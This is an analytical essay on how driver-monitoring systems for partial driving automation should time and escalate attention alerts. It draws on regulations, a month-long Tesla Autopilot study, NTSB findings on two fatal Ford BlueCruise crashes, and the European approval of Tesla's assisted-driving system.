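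A uniform safeguard can also be more selective than a drug given to everyone, because an attention reminder goes only to a driver whom the system judges to be looking away.

### What researchers would need to measure

To settle whether a few drivers account for most of the risk, researchers would have to record several hundred users of partial automation for a year or more, with a camera on each driver's face separate from the car's own monitoring system. For each driver, they would need the miles driven with the system on, the time spent looking away for longer than a set limit, and the number of crashes and near-crashes. They would need the same information for manual driving to see whether automation makes everyone less attentive or mainly affects people who were already careless.

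The analysis should rank drivers by their inattention in the first half of the study and then count their crashes and near-crashes in the second half. This would avoid mistaking bad luck for bad driving. If the least attentive 6% had most of the crashes and near-crashes in the second half, the case for targeting them would be very strong. If they had only about 10% of them, a carmaker would do better to improve the safeguards for everyone.

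AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a closely related study, now under way with the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, that uses recordings of more than 230 drivers, some observed for as long as 18 months. The researchers plan to compare distraction and drowsiness with partial automation on and off, and to examine their role in crashes and near-crashes. They also want to know whether drivers switch the system on because they are getting sleepy or want to do something else.

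The plan is to estimate how common these behaviors are, which could again produce only averages. Publishing the spread between drivers as well would take little extra work, although 6% of 230 drivers is only about 14 people. Carmakers could study far more drivers, since many of their cars already have a camera facing the driver. But they would have to check the camera's readings against video, because the drivers recorded as most attentive might just be the best at fooling the camera.

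## How soon an alert should come

Carmakers have to decide how long a driver may look away before the first attention reminder. An earlier reminder misses fewer lapses in attention but causes more false alarms. The right balance depends on how often the driver is inattentive, so a setting that suits one driver can work badly for another.

### One detector, two drivers

In an example with invented numbers, a monitoring system checks the driver's attention every 10 seconds, or 360 times an hour. It catches 90% of the 10-second windows in which the driver is inattentive and wrongly flags 5% of those in which the driver is attentive. One driver is inattentive 1% of the time and another 20% of the time.

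| | Careful driver | Inattentive driver |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time inattentive | 1% | 20% |
| Correct alerts per hour | 3.2 | 64.8 |
| False alarms per hour | 17.8 | 14.4 |
| Misses per hour | 0.4 | 7.2 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 15% | 82% |

The system is equally accurate for both drivers, but they would judge it very differently. The careful driver has about 356 attentive windows an hour, and a 5% error rate turns them into about 18 false alarms, compared with 3 correct alerts. The inattentive driver hears nearly four times as many alerts, and most of them are correct. Half the alerts would be correct for a driver who was inattentive about 5% of the time.

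The designer could make the system less sensitive, so that it wrongly flags only 1% of attentive windows but catches only 70% of inattentive ones. The careful driver would then get about 14 fewer false alarms an hour and 0.7 more misses, or about 20 fewer false alarms for each extra miss. The inattentive driver would get about 12 fewer false alarms an hour but 14 more misses, so less than one false alarm is avoided for each extra miss.

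The right setting therefore depends on how many false alarms a designer would accept to prevent one miss. If the number is above 20, the strict setting is better for both drivers, so designing for the least vigilant users doesn't make the system worse for the more vigilant one. A number that high is not obviously justified, even though a miss can kill a stranger and a false alarm is only a moment's irritation, because usually nothing is in the way and nearly all misses are harmless too.

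If the designer would accept between 1 and 20 false alarms to prevent one miss, the loose setting suits the careful driver and the strict one suits the inattentive driver. Only an adaptive safeguard can give each of them the better setting, provided that it correctly identifies the driver and that the usually careful driver isn't exhausted on that trip.

A uniform safeguard has to be set by its average effect across drivers. With nine careful drivers for every inattentive one, loosening the system avoids about 7 false alarms for each extra miss. A designer willing to accept 10 false alarms to prevent one miss would keep the strict setting for everyone, although the loose one would suit the nine careful drivers better. Those nine would hear 92% of the additional false alarms, while the inattentive driver would account for 69% of the misses prevented.

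This calculation assumes that drivers respond to every alert, which advocates of designing for the ordinary driver would dispute. If a careful driver grew so used to false alarms that she ignored half of all alerts, the strict setting would correct only 45% of her lapses, while the loose setting would correct 70% if she still trusted it. An inattentive driver has less reason to ignore alerts, because most of the ones he gets are correct.

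A better sensor would ease the conflict more than any choice of setting. For half of the careful driver's alerts to be correct while the system still catches 90% of lapses, it would have to wrongly flag only about 0.9% of attentive windows, down from 5%.

Waiting for more evidence also reduces false alarms. If the system gave an alert only after flagging two windows in a row, and its errors were independent, the careful driver would get about one false alarm an hour. Errors are unlikely to be independent, though, since sunglasses that interfere with the camera in one window will probably do so in the next. Waiting would also delay the alert by 10 seconds, and at 30 meters per second the car would travel another 300 meters in that time.

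### Euro NCAP's limits

Real systems mostly time how long the driver looks away. Euro NCAP counts a single look away from the road as a distraction once it has lasted 3 to 4 seconds. For looks unrelated to driving, makers earn points if the car then immediately gives a visual warning and a sound or vibration. For looks at the mirrors or instruments, makers earn points only for making the car's emergency systems more sensitive, not for warning the driver. This spares drivers some of the most irritating false alarms, the ones that come while they are checking traffic.

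Shorter glances count as a distraction when they add up to 10 seconds within any 30-second period. A driver who repeatedly looks away for 2 seconds and back at the road for 3 would reach that total on the fifth glance, 22 seconds after the first one began. Someone who looked away for 1.5 seconds in every 5 would never reach it, despite looking away 30% of the time. Euro NCAP also accepts other ways of detecting repeated glances, so a carmaker could design its system to catch this pattern.

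Euro NCAP sets separate limits for closed eyes, defining a microsleep as a closure of 1 to 2 seconds and sleep as one of at least 3 seconds. A driver may count as unresponsive after 6 seconds with closed eyes, or after failing to look back at the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning. Sleep warnings must feel more urgent than distraction warnings. For an unresponsive driver, the car must start its emergency procedure no later than 5 seconds after this distinct warning phase begins.

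Euro NCAP does not let drivers adjust the sensitivity, but it lets carmakers suppress repeat warnings. If a car both warns distracted drivers and makes its emergency systems more sensitive, it may stop giving distraction warnings until the next journey once the driver has acknowledged the first.

In the example above, this would cut the careful driver's false alarms from 18 an hour to one at most, but it would also remove nearly all of the inattentive driver's 65 correct alerts. The more sensitive braking would still protect both drivers. For a body that otherwise sets strict limits, this is a large concession to the ordinary driver.

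Euro NCAP covers physical differences between drivers in much more detail than differences in vigilance. Monitoring must work for drivers aged 16 to 80, from women at the 5th percentile of height to men at the 95th, for all six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, and for eyelid openings from 6 to 12 millimeters. It must also cope with beards longer than 150 millimeters. It may fail when the driver wears very dark sunglasses, but the car must then tell the driver within 10 seconds.

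The protocol sets the same limit of 3 to 4 seconds for all these people. Making the camera work for the whole range of bodies is fairer, and it makes a common limit possible, because the system can't time 3 seconds if the camera can't see when they start. But an 80-year-old who reacts slowly may need an earlier alert than a 30-year-old, and the protocol has no separate limit for slower drivers.

Makers must report their true positive rate (90% in the example). The protocol sets no maximum for the false-alarm rate (5% in the example), but Euro NCAP can penalize a car that its test drivers find annoying.

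### What European and UN rules require

Euro NCAP's ratings are voluntary, but the European Union has required cars to have a distraction warning since July 2024, under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023). Its technical annexes, *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), set the time limits. At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn a driver who has looked down for 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. Makers may add 1.5 seconds in difficult conditions that they have declared in advance.

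"Down" means roughly more than 30 degrees below eye level, which includes a phone in the lap and most center screens. The system does not have to warn a driver who stares out of a side window. This narrow definition avoids many false alarms, since people rarely need to look that far down to drive, but it misses anyone distracted by something higher up.

The European Commission tells carmakers to minimize false alarms, but its spot checks count only missed warnings, so 18 false alarms an hour would not in themselves make a car fail. In these checks, a test driver stares at places such as a knee, the glove box and the infotainment screen, and the car fails if it repeatedly warns too late or not at all. The driver wears no glasses or hat and has no beard, unless the carmaker chooses a harder test. Carmakers must also supply evidence that the system works for a representative part of the population.

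Drivers can turn this warning off until the next time they start the car. The car may also turn it off while partial automation is running, if the automation has suitable monitoring of its own.

Paragraph 5.5.4.2 of UN Regulation 171 sets the main limits for partial automation. Above 10 km/h, the car must prompt the driver to look at the road after at most 5 seconds of looking away. Within another 3 seconds it must make the prompt more insistent, always with a sound or vibration. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car must instruct the driver to take direct control within 5 seconds of that escalation. It must begin, within 10 seconds of the first escalation, the response that brings it to a stop.

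A driver who never looks up could therefore travel for 18 seconds, or 540 meters at 30 meters per second, before the car begins to stop. That is about half the 35 seconds that IIHS allows.

The limits for hands are looser. The first request to hold the wheel must come once the driver's hands have been off it for 5 seconds, but the car can wait up to 5 seconds longer if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. This delay is a modest form of state-based adaptation. After the first request, the car has another 10 seconds to add a sound or vibration.

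UNECE's *Proposal for the new 01 series of amendments* (2024) shortens the time drivers may look away from the road before an alert when a car lets them take their hands off the wheel on highways. The regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs lists the proposal as adopted (*UN R171*, 2024). The limit stays at 5 seconds up to 60 km/h, then falls steadily to 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h. A car still travels farther in the time allowed at 130 km/h (126 meters) than at 60 km/h (83 meters). Keeping the distance to 83 meters at 130 km/h would require an alert after 2.3 seconds.

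| Rule | What the system times | Latest first alert |
|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP, driving by hand | A single look away from the road | 3 to 4 seconds |
| EU distraction warning | Looking down | 3.5 seconds from 50 km/h, 6 seconds from 20 km/h |
| UN Regulation 171, hands on | Looking away from any area relevant to driving | 5 seconds |
| UN Regulation 171, hands-free on highways | The same | 5 seconds up to 60 km/h, falling to 3.5 at 130 km/h |

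Someone driving by hand at 100 km/h could thus get a warning after looking at a phone for 3.5 seconds, then switch on hands-on partial automation and be allowed 5 seconds. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) similarly allows carmakers to extend the limit for a long look away from 3 seconds to 4.5 while partial automation is on. The extension must depend on conditions such as whether pedestrians are present or a vehicle is close ahead, and the normal limit must still apply in at least one critical situation.

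The argument for relaxing the limit is reasonable. A car that is steering itself won't drift out of its lane because the driver reads a text, so most glances are less dangerous than in manual driving. But the driver is there for the moments when the automation fails, and the car can't shorten the limit for a hazard it hasn't detected. The relaxation also conflicts somewhat with the same protocol's principle that more assistance requires more engagement, under which a car's score for assistance cannot count for more than its score for driver engagement.

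A driver who is daydreaming with eyes on the road wouldn't exceed any of these limits. The European Transport Safety Council makes this one of its objections to hands-free driving in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). The UNECE amendments deal with part of the problem by requiring an alert when the driver's gaze hasn't moved for "a significant period of time", but they let the maker decide how long that is. Too short a period would trigger alerts for drivers who are watching the road.

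### Allowing for slow responses

An alert prevents a crash only if the driver still has time to act on it. For a driver who looks away just as a hazard comes into view, three periods have to fit into the time before impact:

alert delay + response time + braking allowance ≤ time the hazard is visible

The response time covers looking up, understanding the situation and starting to brake. At 30 meters per second, a car that brakes at 8 meters per second squared needs 56 meters to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.9 seconds without braking. If a stopped truck becomes visible 8 seconds ahead, the alert delay and the driver's response together can take no more than 6.1 seconds.

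Suppose, again with invented figures, that the median driver responds in 1.5 seconds and the slowest tenth take 3 seconds or more. A designer working from the median would allow an alert delay of 4.6 seconds, and half the drivers would brake too late to avoid the truck. Using the 3-second figure instead would shorten the delay to 3.1 seconds, and one driver in ten would brake too late.

The next table applies the same reasoning to the delays in the European and UN rules. Response times are assumed to follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. The last column shows a group that takes twice as long to respond, as drowsy or deeply absorbed drivers might.

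| First alert after | Typical drivers who stop in time | Slower drivers who stop in time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 91% | 53% |
| 3.5 seconds | 85% | 40% |
| 4.5 seconds | 56% | 13% |
| 5 seconds | 30% | 3% |

The two seconds matter this much only because the truck is visible for 8 seconds. If it were visible for 12, 99% of typical drivers would stop in time even with a 5-second delay, and if it were visible for 5, almost none would even with a 3-second delay. In NHTSA's Autopilot investigation, the hazard was visible for less than 5 seconds in 46% of the frontal crashes with usable timing data. An earlier reminder could still have helped some of those drivers, because they may have looked away well before the hazard appeared, and even late braking is better than none. Automatic emergency braking may also have time to act when the driver does not.

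The table also shows why a rule based on typical response times is not enough for the least vigilant users. They look away more often, and if they are tired they probably take longer to recover. Even the 3-second limit is too late for nearly half of the slower group. Euro NCAP's high sensitivity mode gives them at least 200 milliseconds more, but in this example the slowest tenth are at least 1.5 seconds slower than the median.

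Regulators give designers little help in choosing a percentile. UNECE tells makers to take account of the driver's potential reaction time "as relevant to the situation", but gives no figure. In one of its speed-assistance tests, Euro NCAP assumes that every driver takes 1.5 seconds to confirm a new speed limit. Neither body's rules describe how response times vary between drivers.

The evidence behind the UN limits has also been disputed. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), China's delegate asked in January whether any evidence showed that earlier versions of Regulation 171 were safe enough. The head of the drafting group replied that each new version added uses and was not meant to fix safety deficiencies. The chair of the wider working party said the working party would welcome safety data from all delegations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29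 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records that in June delegates adopted the 02 series, which allows more hands-free driving.

Slow drivers need the first alert sooner, but they also need more time between that alert and the car's decision that they are not going to respond. A driver who takes 3.5 seconds to look up would already count as unresponsive under Euro NCAP's definition. The early steps can follow one another quickly because an extra chime does such a driver little harm. Stopping on a busy highway could cause a crash, so it is more important to give slow drivers time to respond before that step. But if the driver has fallen asleep, the car travels another 30 meters for every second it waits.

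## Whether alerts make drivers watch the road

A timely alert prevents a crash only if the driver then watches the road. Cars accept a slight turn of the wheel or a glance at the windshield as a sign of attention, and drivers may learn to do these things without watching the road much. If that is mainly what drivers learn from alerts, stricter monitoring will produce more nudges and glances but may not prevent many crashes.

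### A month with Autopilot

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues at IIHS and MIT (2024) followed 14 people who each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. None had used partial automation before. They had half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road.

Autopilot at the time monitored drivers only by sensing steering torque and did not use the cars' driver-facing camera to check attention. The first reminder was silent. The central screen showed an icon of hands on a wheel, a flashing blue light and an instruction to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did nothing for about 15 seconds, the icon turned red and a tone sounded. More tones followed, and finally the car slowed and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

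The volunteers drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, about one every 3 miles. Only 72 escalated beyond the silent reminder, and 16 of those ended in a lockout. One driver had 12 of the lockouts, and three others had the remaining four.

| Week | Reminders that did not escalate, per 1,000 miles | Escalations per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
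| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

From the first week to the fourth, the rate of reminders rose by 26% and the rate of escalations fell by 64%. Drivers also responded to the silent reminder about 0.4 seconds sooner. Judged only by escalations and response times, the drivers would seem to have become more attentive.

Video of the drivers suggests that alerts did not reliably make them watch the road. Annotators examined each alert along with the 10 seconds before and after it. IIHS reports that in these periods drivers increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel. Around reminders that did not escalate, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the month. Drivers also let go of the wheel sooner after a reminder stopped. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said that people who learn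 that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds will do exactly that.

A more innocent explanation for some of this could be that drivers learned how much force the sensor needed. In the first week, they had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of alerts but were not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. By the fourth week, the figure was 43%. Drivers who had learned to apply enough force would have received fewer alerts while holding the wheel, so a larger share of the remaining alerts would have come when their hands were off it.

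But the number of hands-off alerts also grew. Applying those percentages to the weekly rates gives about 52 per 1,000 miles in the first week and 189 in the fourth. Drivers responded faster, but not by enough to offset the extra reminders. Multiplying the weekly rates by the average length of an alert gives about 16 minutes of alerts per 1,000 miles in the first week and 17 in the fourth.

The study can't show that the alerts caused the disengagement. It had no comparison group driving without alerts, and people tend to relax as they get used to automation, as some of the Volvo drivers did. Without the alerts, the Tesla drivers might have looked away even more. The annotators also did not examine the longer stretches between alerts, when drivers may have behaved differently. The number of warnings varied so much among the 14 drivers that a few probably supplied much of the data.

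### What the drivers learned

If the argument for designing around the ordinary driver is right, needless alerts should make people slower to respond. This study is a reasonable test of that, because drivers already had a hand on the wheel at the start of about half the reminders. They did not start ignoring the reminders, and they responded faster as the month went on. Needless alerts may still slow people's responses over a longer period, or when ignoring them has no consequences.

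The fall in escalations supports the argument for strictness because it suggests drivers will change their behavior to avoid a loud alarm or a lockout. Even the driver with 12 lockouts seems to have learned. All 14 drivers together had only three lockouts in the last two weeks, so at least nine of that driver's 12 came in the first two. But drivers learned to satisfy a torque sensor, which is a poor test of attention, and strict penalties for failing such a test mostly make people better at passing it.

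The lockouts are also a doubtful measure of serious misuse. Annotators could see the driver's hands in nine of the 16 cases, and in eight of those the driver was already touching the wheel when the alerts began. Some of these drivers may have thought holding the wheel was enough, though they would have had to ignore several seconds of tones.

A car with adaptive safeguards could easily have identified the driver with 12 lockouts. But if it had judged everyone by their escalations, as in the worked example earlier, it would have recorded a large improvement in the group while disengagement around alerts was growing. If it had then relaxed its safeguards, it would have rewarded drivers for getting better at timing their responses. A tighten-only rule would limit the damage, but recording where drivers look would be much better than recording how they respond to alerts.

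### Whether a camera solves the problem

Drivers who learn to avoid a camera's alerts should at least be looking up. *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) surveyed 3,475 Subaru owners about a camera-based system that can monitor people who are steering by hand. Of the owners, 87% said they had it on for most or all of their drives, which is some evidence against the fear that annoyed drivers will switch camera monitoring off.

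A survey can't establish whether those owners watched the road more closely, and it doesn't show whether drivers learn to satisfy a camera with quick glances, as the Tesla drivers satisfied the torque sensor with nudges. The two fatal Ford BlueCruise crashes of 2024 are more informative because both cars tracked the driver's gaze with a camera and recorded what it detected.

### Five seconds in San Antonio

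On the evening of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E traveling at about 75 mph with hands-free BlueCruise on hit a Honda stopped in the center lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The Honda's driver died. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. Another driver had just changed lanes to avoid it. The Ford's driver did not react, and its automatic emergency braking did not activate.

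The driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. The NTSB recovered a record of where he looked in the last 5 seconds. The distances in the table assume a constant speed of 74.7 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Where he looked | Length of glance | Distance to the Honda when the glance began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | 1.4 seconds | 167 meters |
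| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 seconds | 120 meters |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 1.6 seconds | 107 meters |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 seconds | 53 meters |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 1.0 second | 40 meters |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 seconds | 7 meters |

The driver looked at the road for a total of 1 second. Another passage in NTSB's report puts the total at no more than 0.4 seconds, but the separate glances add up to 1. With hard braking of 8 meters per second squared, the car needed about 70 meters to stop. Only the glance that began 120 meters away came early enough for him to stop, and he would have had to recognize a stopped car in 0.4 seconds and start braking about a second later.

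People can sometimes spot a hazard in less than half a second, but mainly when they expect one. The NTSB cites laboratory work by Wolfe and colleagues in which viewers detected obvious hazards in clips that short, but half the clips contained a hazard. When Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe put hazards in only 1% of scenes, viewers missed 57% of the hazards. Driving on a quiet highway at night is much more like the second experiment, because hazards are rare.

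Throughout these 5 seconds, the car's monitoring system classed the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Ford's system treated a driver as distracted only after 5 continuous seconds of looking away, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds normally restarted the timer. No single glance at the screen lasted longer than 1.6 seconds, so the timer never came close to its limit, even though he was looking away 80% of the time. Each glance was also within the 2-second limit that NHTSA recommends for in-car devices, so even a single-glance rule that strict would have missed this pattern.

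### Adding up the glances

The car had warned the driver twice, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. Each warning meant that he had looked away continuously for at least 5 seconds, and possibly 8. NTSB added the 4 seconds from his last few glances at the screen and concluded that he was looking away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The car's records for those 30 seconds show only 10 to 13 seconds of looking away, because most of the look that triggered the first warning happened earlier. He may also have looked away at times the car didn't record.

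A cumulative rule, such as Euro NCAP's limit of 10 seconds in any 30, treats such a driver as distracted. If each of the two warnings followed a 5-second look, the total would have reached 10 seconds just as Ford's later warning came, so the cumulative rule would not necessarily have warned him any sooner. However, a brief look at the road reset the count under Ford's rule, whereas the 30-second total would have stayed at 10 seconds or more until the crash, and the car could have kept warning him.

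That assumes nothing reset the total. According to NTSB, Euro NCAP's count restarts after a 2-second look at the road, so a driver who looked back at the road for 3 seconds between glances away, as in the earlier example, would never reach the limit. The San Antonio driver did not look ahead for that long in the last 5 seconds, but the car kept no glance-by-glance record before then. If he watched the road for 2 of the 3 seconds after the later warning, the new count would have been no higher than 5 seconds at impact, and no cumulative warning would have come. NTSB says only that the failure to count repeated short glances may have been a factor.

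The warning 8 seconds before impact came early enough. Braking would have taken 2.1 seconds, which left the driver 5.9 seconds to respond, nearly twice the 3 seconds assumed earlier for slow drivers. He must have looked up, because the warning had stopped by the time the detailed record begins. Then he looked back at the screen. About two weeks later he told Ford that he did not recall any alerts and that "he was definitely paying attention to the road".

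Another chime might therefore have had the same result. A more promising change is to require stronger evidence of attention before the warning stops. If the warning had continued until he had watched the road for 2 full seconds, he would have had a much better chance of noticing the Honda, which was already in view. Such a rule would place little burden on drivers who rarely trigger a warning, and it wouldn't make the warning sound any sooner.

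The driver had no crashes or moving violations on his Texas record, police saw no sign of intoxication, and he had owned the car since new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. Because he did not fit the usual picture of a reckless driver, his case supports designing for the least attentive minutes of driving, whoever is at the wheel. It also favors adapting to the driver's present state over adapting to a long record, since two warnings within half a minute were a better sign of the danger he was in than his years without a violation.

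### Eyes forward in Philadelphia

The other crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on March 3, 2024, on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Hyundai at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, pushing it into a Toyota stopped ahead. The drivers of both stopped cars died. NTSB estimates that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per deciliter, around twice Pennsylvania's legal limit.

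Twenty-six seconds before impact, the car warned the driver to look at the road. Throughout the last 5 seconds, its monitoring system recorded her gaze as on the windshield and classed her as attentive with high confidence. But a cabin camera image taken 2 seconds before impact shows her holding an object that resembles a phone.

NTSB tested whether the system could distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. In a parked Mach-E, investigators reproduced the driver's seating position and asked a volunteer to look at a phone in his line of sight to the road. The system classed this as looking through the windshield, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. When he looked at markers just below the windshield without a phone, it correctly classed his gaze as off the road. The system could estimate the direction of his gaze fairly well but could not detect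 that something was blocking his view.

Phone use is a likely but uncertain explanation. The driver's phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, and investigators could not examine the phone for other activity. She was also drunk and speeding, and a drunk driver can look straight at a stopped car and still react too late. NTSB attributes the crash to a combination of these factors and made separate recommendations on alcohol and speed. Its finding about the monitoring system is only that the system would have let her use a phone without receiving an alert.

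Changing the alert rule would have made no difference, because a 3-second timer, a running total and a threshold based on her own record would all have started from the same false reading that she was watching the road. The same problem arises when drivers deliberately defeat the sensors, as some do. The crash therefore offers little support for any of the three views on how strict the thresholds should be. It does support the foreseeable-misuse argument for designing for the least vigilant users, because a maker can expect people to look at phones and can test whether its system detects them doing so.

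Cameras are still of some use. NTSB considers Ford's combination of gaze and steering monitoring an improvement on steering torque alone, and notes that IIHS and Consumer Reports had both rated BlueCruise favorably compared with other makers' systems. If a relatively good system has these gaps, others probably do too.

### Measuring attention between alerts

To settle the matter, researchers would need to measure the share of time drivers spend looking at the road while partial automation is on, including the long stretches without an alert, and compare it under different alert rules. The separate cameras proposed earlier could record where drivers look. Some cars could have a timer that any brief glance resets, and others a running total that only a 2-second look clears. Assigning the rules to drivers at random would separate the effect of the alerts from the gradual relaxation that comes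 with experience.

A driver can watch the road without being ready to act. NTSB cites research by Victor and colleagues on drivers who see a hazard ahead but expect the automation to handle it. The comparison should therefore also record how quickly drivers respond when the car ahead brakes hard or the automation stops steering.

If drivers under the stricter rule still watched the road more after several months, and the least attentive tenth improved too, that would be strong evidence for a strict uniform safeguard. If they only glanced up more often, without watching the road longer in total or responding faster, then those who favor designing for the average driver would be right that the extra alerts achieve little. If the stricter rule helped some drivers a great deal and only irritated others, an adaptive safeguard would be worth the trouble, provided that it adapted to how much drivers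 watched the road rather than how quickly they silenced its alerts.

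## Who may use the feature and when it is withdrawn

Alerts act on drivers who are already using partial automation, but a carmaker can also control who may switch the feature on, where and how fast it will run, and when a driver loses it. Some of these limits work even when the camera misreads the driver. For example, an 80 mph limit on automated steering applies even to someone who has taped over the lens. Lockouts, however, depend on the same sensors as the alerts, so they share the same errors.

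According to UNECE, UN Regulation 171 requires the system to be off each time the car starts, and allows it to begin assisting only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened and the car has detected no relevant fault. Paragraph 5.1.3 also requires "effective measures" against reasonably foreseeable misuse and unauthorized changes to the car's software and hardware. The preamble says only that systems "shall aim to" prevent misuse, a phrase the regulation reserves for goals that a system may not always achieve. Paragraph 5.1.3 makes no such allowance, but it doesn't list the kinds of misuse or the measures, so what it requires in practice depends largely on what the approving authority accepts.

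### A quiz before the first drive

The simplest kind of access control is the requirement that Dutch drivers pass a tutorial and a quiz before using Tesla's system. The requirement takes a few minutes to meet, applies to everyone and causes no false alarms afterward. It also addresses a problem UNECE acknowledges in its preamble, that neither the regulation nor the approving authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand a manufacturer's instructions.

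A quiz works best for drivers who don't know what the system can and can't do. It may correct someone who thinks "Full Self-Driving" means that the car can drive itself. But a quiz based on the owner's manual can't teach what the manual omits. For example, above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow down for stationary vehicles, and the NTSB found that the Mach-E manual doesn't specifically mention this.

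Knowing the rules doesn't keep people alert. The volunteers in the month-long Autopilot study were trained, and they still looked away more around alerts as the weeks passed. The Tesla owner who told NBC News that he sleeps at the wheel presumably knows he isn't supposed to. A quiz on the rules might even do slight harm if a carmaker treats a pass as proof that any later inattention is entirely the driver's fault.

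### The Dutch approval and the European vote

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD Supervised in April 2026 after more than 18 months of testing. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which followed a parliamentary debate in June, describes more than 1,000 test runs and data from 1.8 million kilometers driven in Europe.

This evidence may not reveal much about the least vigilant users. RDW compared test vehicles that had the system with recent Teslas that lacked it. Tesla reports that in its European engineering vehicles, more than 90% of drivers made at least one relevant check, such as looking in a mirror, before the car crossed a lane line. Professional test drivers probably supervise the car better than owners driving home from work. Tesla has much more data on the attention of owners in North America, but RDW stresses that the American and European versions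 of the system are not comparable. Outsiders can't examine the full assessment, which, according to Popa, has been confidential since Tesla requested this in 2024.

By the time of RDW's June explanation, ordinary owners of nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven a total of about 24 million kilometers in the Netherlands with no "relevant incidents". This is some evidence, but it amounts to only about 600 kilometers per car. If ordinary driving causes around 5 deaths per billion kilometers, one would expect 0.12 deaths over 24 million kilometers, and a system twice as dangerous would still have a 79% chance of causing none. RDW has sensibly made Tesla report every month instead of every year. It has also made more modest claims about the system. When it explained the approval, it said strict driver monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but after the debate it said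 "at least as safe".

Lithuania was the first EU country to recognize the Dutch approval, followed by Estonia (ETSC, *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking*, 2026). Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had also recognized it by mid-September, and Popa notes that none of the five ran its own tests. Germany's transport minister backed EU-wide approval in October (Stan, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*, 2026). Italy's endorsement in November brought Tesla to 12 of the 27 member states, three short of what it needs, according to Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ*.

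Approval across the EU requires a vote by the member states, which may take place on December 15, 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* that the responsible committee discussed the system at two earlier meetings without voting. The European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes first, according to Jakobi in *Tesla Assisted Driving*. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) notes that Tesla has already renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving, a name that should mislead fewer people before they reach the quiz.

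The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which has urged caution throughout, argues in a letter to the European Commission, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, that the Tesla system appears to go beyond even the 02 series of amendments to Regulation 171, which delegates adopted in June. Those amendments allow more hands-free driving and let a car start maneuvers by itself away from highways. In return, manufacturers must report safety-critical events to the authorities and maintain a safety management system, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

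### Limits on roads and speeds

Ford's BlueCruise has a hands-free mode that runs only on certain mapped highways, at up to 80 mph. Its other mode requires hands on the wheel and runs on any type of road with visible lane markings, at up to 113 mph. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph in the hands-free mode, the system switches to the hands-on mode. Work zones do not restrict either mode unless lanes are closed or narrowed.

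Ford also offers cruise control that follows the posted speed limit, but drivers can use BlueCruise without it or set the cruise control to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. This mattered in the Philadelphia crash, where the car was going 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone. With braking of 8 meters per second squared, a car going 45 mph stops in about 25 meters, while a car going 72 mph is still going about 56 mph after braking over the same distance.

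NTSB (2026) asks the Department of Transportation for guidelines that include maximum speeds based on what each system can do. It also asks Ford to reduce how much speeding its system permits in new vehicles. The argument for applying such limits to everyone is that every driver has the same sensors. If the cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph, it gives a careful driver at 75 mph no more help than a careless one. The careful driver is more likely to see the stopped car, but also loses little from a cap near the posted limit.

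A cap well below the speed of traffic would be harder to defend, because it could obstruct other cars and lead drivers to switch the system off. Tesla used a similar argument when it asked European regulators to let its system exceed the speed limit to match surrounding traffic. It examined 708 European samples in which the system had exceeded the detected limit, and found that in 98% of the high-speed cases the system drove no faster than the median speed of nearby vehicles. This argument is reasonable for highways, but on a city street, matching the speed of traffic does not make a collision less dangerous for a pedestrian.

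RDW has since approved Tesla's request to reduce how far the system may exceed speed limits in Europe from 50% to 10%, according to Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. On a street with a limit of 50 km/h, this lowers the system's maximum speed from 75 km/h to 55 and the braking distance from 27 meters to 15.

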